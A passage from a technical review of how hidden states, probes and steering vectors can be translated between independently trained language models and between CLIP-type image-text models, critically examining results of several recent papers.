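The pairs that work produce readable, relevant answers with only a single matrix joining the two models. Their grades of 3.9 to 4.7 are well below the 6.5 to 7.1 that large models earn on their own, and closer to the 4.0 of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model. A human rater who didn't know which model wrote each answer gave the better joined models 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for large single models. Some answers get stuck repeating a phrase. Others have stray spaces inside words, as when OLMo 3 7B with Llama's output head wrote "Compani on" and "C a re".

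Such breaks suggest a difficulty that better anchors would not remove. A final hidden state is used to predict the next token, and models with different tokenizers predict different tokens. If the source model's next token is "198", its state does not yet determine the last digit of the year, but a target model with one token for the whole year needs that digit to predict the token. The theorem about identical predictions assumes a shared vocabulary for the same reason.

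Gorbett and Jana also report a minimum size for the source model, because every pair with a source below 4 billion parameters did badly, even when the tokenizers were identical. The source's own ability does not explain this, since Qwen2.5 0.5B scores 4.0 alone but 1.2 through Llama 8B's output head. However, the small sources have 0.27, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and the next has 4 billion, so the threshold could be anywhere between 1 and 4 billion. All of the small sources also feed much larger targets, so the results don't separate the effect of source size from that of the size gap. Chen and colleagues found no such minimum. When they stitched GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, into GPT-2 medium, it lost almost nothing.

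### Tokenizer overlap as a predictor

For the larger models, Gorbett and Jana attribute success or failure mainly to the tokenizers. Their exact match rate is the share of tokens that agree at corresponding positions when both tokenizers split the same text. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, this rate correlates with the grade at 0.898. A second measure, the number of vocabulary entries the two tokenizers share divided by the number of distinct entries across both, correlates at 0.822.

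The best support for the idea that tokenizer similarity matters comes from Mistral Nemo, a model made by the French company Mistral. Translation works between Mistral Nemo and Apertus, a Swiss model with almost the same tokenizer, but fails between Mistral Nemo and Mistral 7B, which has the same developer but a different tokenizer. So a common developer is neither necessary nor sufficient for translation to work.

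The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper lists grades for 18 of the larger pairs, and the correlation is 0.91 across all of them but only 0.38 among the 11 that work. Tokenizer overlap mostly separates pairs that work from pairs that don't, and six of the seven failures have Gemma 3 or Mistral 7B as the target. Anything else unusual about those models could produce the same correlation. A map from Gemma 12B to Gemma 27B would show whether large Gemma models work when the tokenizers agree, but the list doesn't include that pair. The seventh failure is Qwen 14B into Mistral Nemo. The reverse direction works well with the same match rate, so tokenizer overlap alone can't explain the failure.

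The match rate may also exaggerate how differently the tokenizers cut text. Gorbett and Jana give a rate of 0.227 for Gemma and Qwen3, yet Ognev and colleagues found that 93% of text windows had one token from each of four tokenizers, including those of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. One possible reason is that an extra cut shifts every later token. If only one tokenizer splits "1989" in "In 1989 the wall fell", one token in five matches by position, although both tokenizers cut four of the five words identically.

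Another possible reason is the way vocabularies record spaces. Gemma and Mistral 7B mark a preceding space with one symbol, while Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral Nemo use another. *TokSuite* (2025), a set of models built to isolate the effect of the tokenizer, therefore converts such markers to a common form before comparing vocabularies. If Gorbett and Jana compared the raw entries, the word "the" with a space before it would count as a different token in Gemma than in Qwen. In every pair they list with a vocabulary overlap below 0.1, the two models use different symbols.

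Some of the same models translate poorly even with clean anchors. Kim and colleagues fitted ridge maps from the middle layer of each of nine models to that of Llama 3.2 3B, using only characters where the tokenizers agree. They then searched for the right state among 4,096 candidates.

| Source model | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.6% |
| Falcon3 3B | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 98.9% |
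| Qwen3 4B | 98.6% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 0.1% |

Gemma and Mistral 7B fail again, which suggests that the cause lies in the models themselves. Apertus also fails, even though Qwen 7B could generate text through Apertus's output head. But Ognev and colleagues had no failures when they fitted ridge maps in all twelve directions between four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 1B, at about 85% of the way through each network. The maps explained 61% of the variance on average.

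These two studies differ in model size, depth and number of anchors (40,000 versus 1.7 million). They may also differ in outliers, the enormous vectors that a few tokens have in some models, which can dominate a least-squares fit. Ognev and colleagues checked that their four models had none at the chosen layers, and Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded vectors more than twice the median length from training. Outliers could explain failures like Gemma's even if the tokenizers were the same.

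Only training models that differ solely in their tokenizer can settle how much the tokenizer matters. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) uses this method to study how closely a single bilingual model aligns its two languages. English and German sentences reached a high alignment score at layer 13 with a tokenizer built for 419 languages, and at layer 10 with one built for two. The tokenizer thus affects how the earlier layers organise text, though not uniformly, since alignment for Chinese fell when the tokenizer went from five languages to two. The *TokSuite* models would allow the same comparison between models, but they would be a favourable case for an affine map because they start training with identical vectors for the tokens they share.

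### Whether only the last layers align

Gorbett and Jana's most far-reaching claim is that linear alignment occurs only in the last one or two layers. They take this as a sign that the models have similar outputs rather than shared reasoning. They fitted maps between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B at several depths, passed the translated states to the target model's output head, and scored the answers on 100 MMLU questions.

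| Depth of the states | Qwen → Llama | Llama → Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter, one half and three quarters | 0% | 0% |
| One layer before the last | 67% | 0% |
| Last layer | 70% | 58% |

The zeros don't show that the maps failed. A map fitted between middle layers approximates the target's middle-layer state, and the experiment sends this straight to the output head, skipping the layers in between. Even a perfect translation would arrive in a form that the output head was never trained to read. Researchers do sometimes apply the output head to earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, but they use it to find out how late in the network an answer becomes readable, as *Alignment without Transfer* does for the capital of France. The experiment needs a control that sends the target's own middle-layer state directly to its output head. If Llama's own state at layer 16 also scores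 0% in that test, the experiment provides no evidence about translation.

The same flaw may explain the odd result one layer before the end. Gorbett and Jana suggest that mapping from Qwen's 3,584 dimensions to Llama's 4,096 is more forgiving than the reverse. But at the last layer the reverse map matches Llama's own score, so losing dimensions doesn't visibly lower the score there. A simpler explanation is that Qwen's last layer changes the state so much that Qwen's output head can't decode the state from the layer before, while Llama's can.

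The paper also reports that the residual of the ridge fit was about 10⁻¹² at every depth, the limit of the computer's precision, and says that the middle layers fit the training pairs to that precision. This figure is probably the residual of the equation (XᵀX + λI)M = XᵀY, which measures how accurately the solver computed M, not how close XM comes to Y. It can't be the error of the fit, because each target coordinate has about 4,000 free parameters and 1.55 million pairs to match. An error of zero would mean that an exact affine map connects the two models at every depth, but the paper concludes the opposite, and its error on new text levelled off at about 0.86 when mapping OLMo 3 7B to Llama 8B. Held-out R² at each depth would have tested the fit directly.

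Experiments that keep the target's remaining layers, or compare states at the same depth, have found middle-layer maps that work. Zhou and colleagues' rotations retrieved sentences best in the middle of the network. Kim and colleagues' four successful ridge maps connect middle layers, although they explain only 36–44% of the variance in Llama's states. Ognev and colleagues trained one feature dictionary for four models and found that translating through it worked slightly better at mid-depth (65% of variance explained) than near the end (60%).

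Kim and colleagues also had the target model's upper layers predict the next token from a translated state. They translated the source model's middle-layer state at the last token of a text and put it in place of the target's own. The translator included two small nonlinear networks shared by all the models, so it was not purely affine. They used Llama and the four models that had passed their test, with 1,000 texts for each direction.

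The joined model predicted the same token as the complete target model 72–88% of the time, while the two complete models agreed with each other only 59–67% of the time. The loss rose by at most 0.07, except when OLMo was the target, where it rose by 0.27 to 0.38. Replacing the state with zeros raised the loss by 4.5 to 8.7. The upper layers can clearly use the translated state, but they could also draw on the target's own states for all earlier tokens, which stayed in place. A translated state from a different text would be a fairer control than zeros, because a state of zeros never occurs in the target.

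Jiralerspong and Bricken studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, almost the same two models as in the depth experiment. They fitted a purely linear map between the middle layers and used it to translate the directions of individual features from one model to the other. They then steered both models along a feature's direction and had a language model compare the effects. Features that a standard joint dictionary had assigned mainly to one model fell into two groups, many for which the two models' behaviour was judged identical and many whose effect did not transfer at all.

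## Probes and steering vectors moved between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Affine maps often move a single direction between models instead of whole hidden states. The direction may be a probe, which measures how strongly a concept is present, or a steering vector, which pushes the model towards the concept. Researchers often use one vector as both, but probes and steering vectors have to be moved between models by different rules. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026), Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker moved both kinds of vector between Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Most of the vectors still worked when moved by the right rule, but probes moved into Gemma by the wrong rule became almost useless.

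### Two rules for moving a direction

An affine map from model A's hidden states to model B's has the form h_B ≈ M_(A→B) h_A + b, and a separately fitted map in the other direction has the form h_A ≈ M_(B→A) h_B + b′.

A steering vector δ is a difference between two hidden states, so the offset cancels and the steering vector for B is

δ_B = M_(A→B) δ.

A probe w gives the score w·h_A, and the reverse map turns this into a linear score on B's state:

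w·h_A ≈ w·(M_(B→A) h_B + b′) = (M_(B→A)ᵀ w)·h_B + w·b′.

The probe for B is therefore

w_B = M_(B→A)ᵀ w.

The constant w·b′ shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change their order. Chen and colleagues had already used both rules between models of one family.

If the map is orthogonal, probes and steering vectors move by the same matrix. When M_(A→B) = Q, the reverse map is Qᵀ, and its transpose is Q. For any other invertible M that relates the models exactly, the reverse map is M⁻¹, so the probe moves by (M⁻¹)ᵀ. (M⁻¹)ᵀ and M give the same direction for every vector only if M is an orthogonal matrix times a constant.

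For example, suppose B has the same two coordinates as A, except that the second is a hundred times larger. Then M_(A→B) = diag(1, 100) and M_(B→A) = diag(1, 0.01). Suppose also that the vector (1, 0.1) is used as both a probe and a steering vector.

| Role in B | Right rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | (1, 10) | (1, 0.001) |
| Probe | (1, 0.001) | (1, 10) |

The state (3, 2) in A scores 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The same input has the state (3, 200) in B, where the correctly moved probe also gives 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The wrongly moved probe gives 3 + 2,000 = 2,003.

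Suppose the concept raises A's first coordinate by 2 on average and has no effect on the second, and both coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it (0.5 is guessing). A's probe has an AUROC of 0.92. The right rule preserves this, while the wrong rule reduces it to 0.50. In A's coordinates, the wrongly moved probe computes h₁ + 1,000 h₂, so the irrelevant coordinate almost entirely determines the score. The weight on h₂ is this large because the factor of 100 is applied twice, once in the probe's weight and once in B's larger coordinate.

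An orthogonal map does only slightly better than the wrong rule here, with an AUROC of 0.56. The best rotation leaves both axes where they are, so the probe stays (1, 0.1) and computes h₁ + 10 h₂.

### Twelve moves between three models

Sadeghi and Becker took hidden states from a layer about 44% of the way through instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts (Wikipedia sentences and first halves of sentences) and chose the penalty on 3,200 more. They used only the state at each text's last token, where all three models have processed the same words.

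The concepts were truthfulness, with true and false answers to the same questions, and sentiment, with positive and negative reviews. For each concept, the steering vector Δμ is the usual difference between the average states of texts with and without it. The probe starts from the same difference but puts less weight on directions in which texts of the same class vary widely:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

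where Σ is the covariance of the states within each class and λ controls how strong the correction is. The correction matters. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ used as a probe scored between 0.60 and 0.89.

The three models form six ordered pairs, which gives twelve cases across the two concepts. The table compares each moved vector with the target model's own. For probes, it shows the moved probe's AUROC as a share of the AUROC of the target's own probe, after subtracting 0.5 from both. For steering vectors, it shows the moved vector's effect on the model's preference for true answers or positive words, as a share of the effect of the target's own vector. The strengths are set so that both vectors disturb predictions on unrelated text equally.

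| Concept and move | Probe, right rule | Probe, wrong rule | Probe, orthogonal map | Steering, right rule | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama → Qwen | 81% | 62% | 80% | 64% | 61% |
| Truth, Llama → Gemma | 89% | 10% | 89% | 44% | 30% |
| Truth, Qwen → Llama | 83% | 74% | 83% | 54% | 39% |
| Truth, Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 10% | 90% | 53% | 21% |
| Truth, Gemma → Llama | 91% | 83% | 93% | 62% | −13% |
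| Truth, Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 87% | 90% | 69% | −3% |
| Sentiment, Llama → Qwen | 89% | 84% | 95% | 93% | 85% |
| Sentiment, Llama → Gemma | 86% | −10% | 57% | 72% | 32% |
| Sentiment, Qwen → Llama | 91% | 86% | 95% | 65% | 45% |
| Sentiment, Qwen → Gemma | 91% | 17% | 76% | 70% | 28% |
| Sentiment, Gemma → Llama | 91% | 86% | 93% | 70% | 5% |
| Sentiment, Gemma → Qwen | 91% | 85% | 93% | 81% | 7% |

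With the right rules, probes keep 81–91% of their performance and steering vectors keep 44–93% of their effect. Probes keep a larger share than steering vectors in eleven of the twelve cases. Sadeghi and Becker take this to mean that models tend to be more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

Probes' advantage over steering vectors is weaker than the percentages suggest, because AUROC can't rise above 1. A probe that starts at 0.97 and loses a third of the separation between the two classes still keeps about 84% of the amount by which its AUROC exceeded chance. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation itself, moved probes kept 65–79% of it, and they did better than steering vectors in nine of the twelve cases instead of eleven. By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, nine cases were inconclusive. The cases also share three models, so one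 unusual model would affect eight of the twelve.

Results for a third concept, "unknown", give this tendency more support. Sadeghi and Becker built its vectors from questions the models could or could not answer. Moved probes kept 89–96% of their performance, but moved steering vectors achieved only 30–79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that the target model's own vector produced. Probes transferred better than steering vectors in all six moves on either measure.

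### A map that fits the concept texts poorly

The maps explained 48–70% of the variance on held-out neutral text, but only 23–47% on the sentiment texts and 13–26% on the truthfulness texts.

Part of the drop may come from how R² is calculated. R² compares the map's error with how much the target's states vary, and short answers to questions probably resemble one another more than random Wikipedia sentences do. If the variance of the states is half as large and the error stays the same, an R² of 0.6 becomes 0.2. The rest of the drop is probably because the map fits poorly in directions where its anchors vary little, as with the losses Gorbett and Jana saw when they used unrelated anchor texts.

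Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that some of the lost steering effect may come from the map rather than from differences in how the models represent truth or sentiment. Adding some unlabelled questions and reviews to the anchors, the remedy that worked for Gorbett and Jana, would help separate the two explanations.

A map's R² doesn't reliably predict how much of its effect a vector keeps after being moved. The map from Gemma to Qwen had an R² of 0.13 on the truthfulness texts, yet the vector moved with it kept 69% of its effect. The maps into Gemma had the highest R² on neutral text, 0.69 and 0.70, but truthfulness vectors moved into Gemma kept the least of their effect, 44% and 53%.

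### What is different about Gemma

The hidden states of the three models differ in scale. At the layers used, a typical state has a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. The average variance per dimension within a class is about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma.

This overall difference in scale can't explain why the wrong rule fails, because a single factor between the models affects neither the probe results nor the steering results. Multiplying a probe by a constant leaves the order of its scores unchanged. For steering, Sadeghi and Becker scale each moved vector to length 1 before setting its strength in the target model, as Vitenko did within the Qwen family.

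Uneven stretching explains these failures in Gemma transfers. Under the wrong rule, probes moved into Gemma keep between −10% and 17% of their performance, while the other moved probes keep 62–87%. Steering vectors instead fail when moved out of Gemma. Both failures involve the matrix that maps another model into Gemma. The wrong rule applies this matrix to probes moved into Gemma and its transpose to steering vectors moved out. In each case, the stretch counts twice, as in the two-dimensional example, and the directions in which Gemma's states vary most dominate the result.

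Gemma's own mean differences show the same unevenness. They steer the model, but as probes they are barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker infer that most of the sentiment vector's length lies in directions unrelated to sentiment. This would explain why the sentiment vectors moved into Gemma from Llama and Qwen keep 72% and 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, even though their cosines with it are −0.17 and −0.02. A low cosine with Gemma's own vector is therefore not enough reason to reject a map.

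The orthogonal map does about as well as the right rule for ten of the twelve probes. It does worse on the two sentiment probes moved into Gemma, where it keeps 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for the right rule. A rotation can't reduce a probe's weight on a direction that Gemma stretches. The truthfulness probes moved into Gemma aren't affected, perhaps because they already put little weight on the stretched directions.

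Sadeghi and Becker used the orthogonal map only for probes. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested rotations for steering. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted maps directly between two models' word directions using 6,000 words, then steered with 300 others. The tests covered 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Steering towards "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely, so they compared how the moved vector and the target model's own vector affected about 2,500 other words.

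| Map | Rank correlation, middle layers | Rank correlation, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with rescaling | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The map in the middle row rescales the source's vectors to have equal spread along their main directions, rotates them, and then rescales them to match the target's spread. It performs nearly as well as the general linear map fitted by ridge regression, so almost all of that map's advantage over a rotation comes from rescaling different directions by different amounts.

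The length of a hidden state is also a poor guide to how hard to push it. Sadeghi and Becker scaled the push to a fraction of the state's length. A fraction of 0.1 suited Llama and Qwen, but in Gemma it disturbed unrelated predictions about a hundred times as much, so they used 0.01 there. The variances suggest that this is because Gemma's states vary less relative to their length. A Llama state has a length of 10, and its 4,096 entries each have a variance of about 0.01, so it typically lies about √41 ≈ 6.4 from its class average. A Gemma state has 3,840 entries and a length of 40,000, but typically lies only about 4,000 to 5,000 from its class average. Most of a Gemma state must therefore be a constant part common to all texts, which the offset of an affine map absorbs. A push of a tenth of the length is about as large as the variation between texts in Gemma, but only about a sixth of it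 in Llama.

### Norm calibration in StateBridge

When translated states go into another network's layers, their length can matter as well as their direction. Norm calibration rescales them to the length those layers normally receive. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to pass messages between copies of one language model that act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and judge. Each copy receives the previous one's final hidden states instead of its text. The copies share the same weights, so this is not translation between independently trained models, but it faces a similar problem because final hidden states have to replace input embeddings, the token vectors that the first layer normally receives. In Qwen3 4B, the final states are about 140 times as long as the input embeddings.

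The method has three steps.

1. **Rotation.** Take the last 64 hidden states of the message and the input embeddings of the same 64 tokens. Centre both sets and whiten them, which gives all their main directions equal spread. Find the best rotation from one set to the other, then restore the spread and mean of the embeddings.
2. **Rescaling.** Give every resulting vector the average length of the model's input embeddings.
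3. **Anchoring.** Move each vector 30% of the way towards the nearest embedding in the vocabulary.

Peng and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time and averaged Qwen3 4B's scores over five benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and programming.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| All three steps | 82.4 |
| Without anchoring | 80.2 |
| Without rescaling | 79.5 |
| Ridge regression instead of the rotation | 74.9 |
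| Random vectors | 48.8 |
| Ordinary text messages | 78.9 |

Rescaling and anchoring appear to help a little, but the scores are noisy. On medical questions, the score was 66.7 without moving the vectors, 64.0 after moving them 10% of the way to the nearest embedding, and 71.3 after moving them 20%. Differences of two or three points in the average are therefore weak evidence.

It is also unclear what the rescaling corrects. Peng and colleagues write that the gap in length persists after the first step. But that step ends by giving the vectors the mean and spread of the input embeddings, so by their own formula a 140-fold gap can't remain. The rescaling in the second step would then mainly make the vectors equal in length.

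The comparison with ridge regression has a similar problem. In 2,560 dimensions, whitening places 64 vectors at almost equal distances apart, whatever the message was. A rotation can then match the two sets nearly perfectly, and restoring the spread gives back approximately the embeddings of the message's own tokens, which is just the text. Peng and colleagues prove that ridge regression with a small penalty does the same. If they fitted a separate map for each message, as the formulas imply, the two versions should perform alike. The 7.5-point gap suggests that they pooled several messages or used a large penalty. The gap therefore isn't clean evidence that preserving angles is what matters, and the complete map isn't a rotation anyway because it includes whitening.

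Overlong vectors may cause problems because the layers could hardly change them. Adding an update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns it by 45 degrees, but the same update turns a vector of length 140 by only 0.4 degrees. Peng and colleagues argue that overlong vectors would dominate the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. That explanation is less likely for Qwen3, which divides each vector by its length before computing attention.

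### Differences in scale that an affine map can't absorb

An affine map can correct any difference in scale that is the same for every input. If the target's states are the source's multiplied by 1,000, W = 1,000 I translates them exactly. If each coordinate has its own fixed factor, a diagonal W does. An affine map generally can't reproduce the effect of dividing each vector by its own length, because that factor changes from one input to the next.

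Affine maps preserve midpoints, which gives a simple test.

| Source state | Second coordinate doubled | Divided by its length |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 4) | (0, 8) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 2), the midpoint | (1, 4) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| Midpoint of the first two results | (1, 4) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Doubling a coordinate passes the test. Dividing each state by its length fails, with an error of 0.40, which is large for vectors of length 1. A small nonlinear network could learn the division, but no network could undo it, because the states (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8).

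The division is nearly affine if the vectors share a large constant part, because their lengths are then almost equal and each is divided by nearly the same number. For (10, 0) and (10, 2), with the midpoint (10, 1), the same test gives an error of only 0.005. Gemma's states appear to share such a part, so although they are large, normalising them should make an affine map only slightly less accurate.

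The normalisation inside transformers limits which maps a later layer can compensate for. Ashkboos and colleagues showed by construction that it can compensate for a rotation. The map M = diag(1, 100), however, leaves the length of (1, 0) unchanged and makes (0, 1) a hundred times longer, so the correction needed after normalisation depends on the input. Murphy and Brostow prove that a fixed matrix can compensate for M only if M is an orthogonal matrix times a constant.

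Chen and colleagues moved sparse autoencoders between GPT-2 models using maps that translated unnormalised hidden states. Existing GPT-2 autoencoders normalise each state first, and an affine map applied before a normalisation can't simply be merged with the weights after it. They therefore trained new autoencoders that take unnormalised states as input.

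## Image-text models of the CLIP type

OpenAI's CLIP and similar models turn images and texts into vectors in one shared space and scale every vector to length 1. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) fitted a rotation between pairs of such models from different developers, using only their image vectors. The same rotation, with a separate offset for texts, also brought the two models' text vectors close together. A company that stores billions of image vectors could use such a rotation to switch models without processing every image again.

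### Contrastive training and the modality gap

A CLIP-type model consists of an image encoder f and a text encoder g. Its developers train it on images with captions, about 400 million pairs in CLIP's case. Each training step takes a batch of pairs and scores every image x against every caption y by

s(x, y) = f(x)·g(y) / τ,

where the temperature τ is a number learned in training. Because the vectors have length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The model's probability that caption y belongs to image x is exp(s(x, y)) divided by the sum of exp(s(x, y′)) over all captions y′ in the batch. Contrastive training raises the probability of the true caption for each image, and likewise of the true image for each caption. Google's SigLIP makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair instead.

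However, matching image and text vectors don't end up in the same place, because images occupy one region of the sphere and texts another. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* and traced it to the random initialisation of the two encoders combined with contrastive training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it on a million pairs in *Anisotropic Modality Align*. The average image and text vectors were 0.39 apart, but the gap is more than a constant shift, since moving the texts by that difference still left 89% of the average squared distance between an image and its caption.

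Contrastive training does not necessarily close the gap between image and text vectors, because a model with a wider gap can have the same loss. Take any CLIP-type model and give its vectors one extra coordinate, so that images become (0.8 f(x), 0.6) and texts become (0.8 g(y), −0.6). The vectors still have length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Each dot product k becomes 0.64k − 0.36. Multiplying the temperature by 0.64 undoes the rescaling, and the constant cancels in the probabilities, so the new model makes the same predictions. Yet an image and a caption with identical vectors in the old model have a cosine of only 0.28 in the new one. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* that for large batches, the two-way loss even contains a term that rewards a difference between the distributions of image and text vectors.

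The gap between image and text embeddings makes the result of Gupta and colleagues surprising. Many different maps agree on the region that images occupy but disagree on the region that texts occupy, so a map fitted on images could easily fail on texts.

### A rotation fitted on images, applied to texts

Gupta and colleagues tested three main pairs of models:

- OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and a model of the same design trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs
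- OpenAI's larger CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP
- CLIP ViT-L/14 and Meta's FLAVA

The anchors were photographs from five classification datasets: Oxford Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog), CIFAR-100, Caltech-101, STL10 and the texture collection DTD. The texts were class names in a standard phrase, such as "a photo of a beagle, a type of pet".

They subtracted the mean image vector of each model, found the best rotation Q by the Procrustes method, and added the target's mean back. For texts, they kept Q but used the mean text vectors:

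image: Q(f − μ_image) + μ′_image

text: Q(g − μ_text) + μ′_text

Here μ is a mean in the source model and μ′ is the corresponding mean in the target. This gives two affine maps that share one matrix. If a single rotation related the models exactly, it would map each source mean to the corresponding target mean, and the offsets would be zero.

According to the project page for *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, the average cosine between translated and true vectors on Oxford Pets rose from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9 for images and between 0.6 and 0.8 for texts. Retrieval of the right class name went from near chance to nearly perfect. Image retrieval also improved greatly, but that test counts any picture of the right class as a hit, so it is much easier than Zhou and colleagues' test of finding the one matching sentence among a thousand.

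The offset accounts for some of the cosine. Always predicting the target's mean text vector, whatever the input, would give an average cosine equal to the length of that mean. When two random texts have an average cosine of 0.5, this constant prediction scores 0.71. Short phrases built from one template resemble each other, so a rise from zero to between 0.6 and 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. Gupta and colleagues also tried a rotation without an offset. Cosines were much lower but retrieval hardly changed, so retrieval is better evidence that the rotation itself carries over to texts.

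Another test matches translated images with translated class names. Any rotation without offsets, even a random one, must pass this test because it preserves dot products (Qf·Qg = f·g for every orthogonal Q). For such a rotation, the test measures the source model's accuracy, which explains why translated vectors sometimes classify better than the target model. Matching translated images with the target's own texts, or the target's images with translated texts, is more informative. Accuracy was also high in these mixed tests.

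Aligning CLIP and FLAVA required few anchors. Accuracy levelled off once the fit included 10 to 15 of the 37 breeds, or roughly 800 to 1,200 photographs, even for breeds left out of the fit. Fitting on texts instead of photographs aligned images less well. This is expected for Oxford Pets, because 37 class names placed in the same phrase can fix a rotation in at most 36 of several hundred directions.

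A rotation fitted on Oxford Pets also aligned texts from Caltech-101, and the reverse worked too. But Gupta and colleagues recomputed the means in both models for each new dataset, so the complete affine map may not transfer even though the rotation does. A user would need some images and texts from the new domain, not necessarily paired, to estimate the offsets.

Applying one rotation from a first model to a second, and then another from the second to a third, worked almost as well as a rotation fitted directly between the first and third. For models whose vectors differ in size, such as CLIP ViT-B/32 with 512 entries and ViT-L/14 with 768, Gupta and colleagues used a rectangular matrix that keeps lengths and angles, and accuracy again remained high.

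### From shared scores to a shared rotation

Gupta and colleagues also give a four-step theoretical argument for a common rotation. The steps here are for models of equal width d, where f′ and g′ are the target's encoders.

1. Show a model an image x, its true caption, and other captions drawn at random. By Bayes' rule, the chance that caption y is the true one is proportional to r(x, y) = p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)). The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these chances, so the score must be log r(x, y) plus a number that may depend on x. The caption-to-image half of the loss requires log r(x, y) plus a number that may depend only on y. Both can hold only if the number is constant. The quantity log r is called pointwise mutual information, and it measures how much likelier the caption becomes once one sees the image.
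2. Suppose both training sets are filtered versions of one underlying distribution, and the filters act on images and texts independently. The pointwise mutual information is then the same in both sets up to a constant, and so are the optimal scores.
3. Suppose the dot products are equal as well. Choose d texts as anchors and make their target vectors the columns of a matrix G′. If G′ is invertible, the proof of linear identifiability for language models carries over, with captions in place of tokens, and gives f′(x) = A f(x) with the same matrix A for every image. Using d images as anchors gives g′(y) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ g(y) for texts.
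4. All vectors have length 1, so A must preserve the length of every image vector. If the images are varied enough, only an orthogonal A can do this. For an orthogonal matrix (A⁻¹)ᵀ = A, so the same rotation moves images and texts.

Step 3 of the argument needs equal dot products, but step 2 shows only that optimal scores agree up to a constant, and models may also differ in temperature. The model with the extra coordinate makes the same predictions as the original, yet two images at right angles in the original have a cosine of 0.36 in the new model, so no rotation relates the two models. Subtracting the image mean and the text mean separately fixes this, because each centred vector is then 0.8 times the corresponding centred vector in the original model. This suggests a reason for the centring that Gupta and colleagues use. In general, the shared score allows a rotation with a scale factor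 and a separate offset for each modality.

The images are "varied enough" for step 4 if no nonzero symmetric matrix M satisfies fᵀMf = 0 for all the image vectors f. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so at least that many images are necessary, which is 131,328 for d = 512 and 295,296 for d = 768. None of the five datasets is that large. The 37 pet names are also too few to supply the hundreds of text anchors in step 3. The theorem therefore applies only if the two models' scores agree over a much wider range of images and texts than any of these datasets contains.

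Gupta and colleagues extend the result to scores that agree only approximately. If the dot products differ by at most ε, a linear map exists with error at most ε√d/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of G′. The columns of G′ have length 1, so σ is at most 1. Even with σ = 1, the bound for ε = 0.05 and d = 768 is 1.4, about the distance between two perpendicular unit vectors. The measured alignment is far better than this bound guarantees.

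### Rotations against freer maps

CLIP-type models fix the length of their vectors at 1, which rules out a kind of stretching that language models allow. Stretching all image vectors by an invertible matrix M and all text vectors by (M⁻¹)ᵀ changes no dot product, so it can't be detected from the scores alone. The last hidden states and output head of one language model can differ from another's in this way, which is why the theorem about identical predictions gives only a general linear map. In a CLIP-type model, the stretched vectors would no longer have length 1. The shared training objective and the dot-product score therefore favour a linear relation, and the fixed length favours a rotation.

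Gupta and colleagues compared the rotation with an unrestricted linear map and a small neural network, all fitted on images. The freer maps gave higher cosines for images but did worse at matching the target's images with translated class names. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the freer maps distort the relation between images and texts. The results on texts alone are less clear. In the main paper, the rotation has the higher text cosine on Oxford Pets, but in the appendix the freer maps are ahead across Oxford Pets, Caltech-101 and CIFAR-100. Retrieval of class names was similar for all three maps.

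The comparison is also unfair to the linear map. A text vector works as a probe on image vectors, so by the rule for moving probes in step 3, if A moves the images, (A⁻¹)ᵀ should move the texts. Gupta and colleagues applied A itself to the texts, which is correct only if A is a rotation. A fairer test would fit a linear map from the target's images to the source's and apply its transpose to the source's texts. Until someone runs that test, the linear map's poor performance is weak evidence that the true relation is a rotation.

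### How filtering changes the optimal score

Step 2 makes two assumptions about filtering. The first is that a pair's chance of entering a training set is the product of a factor for the image and a factor for the text. The second is that the average text factor is the same for every image, and the average image factor is the same for every text.

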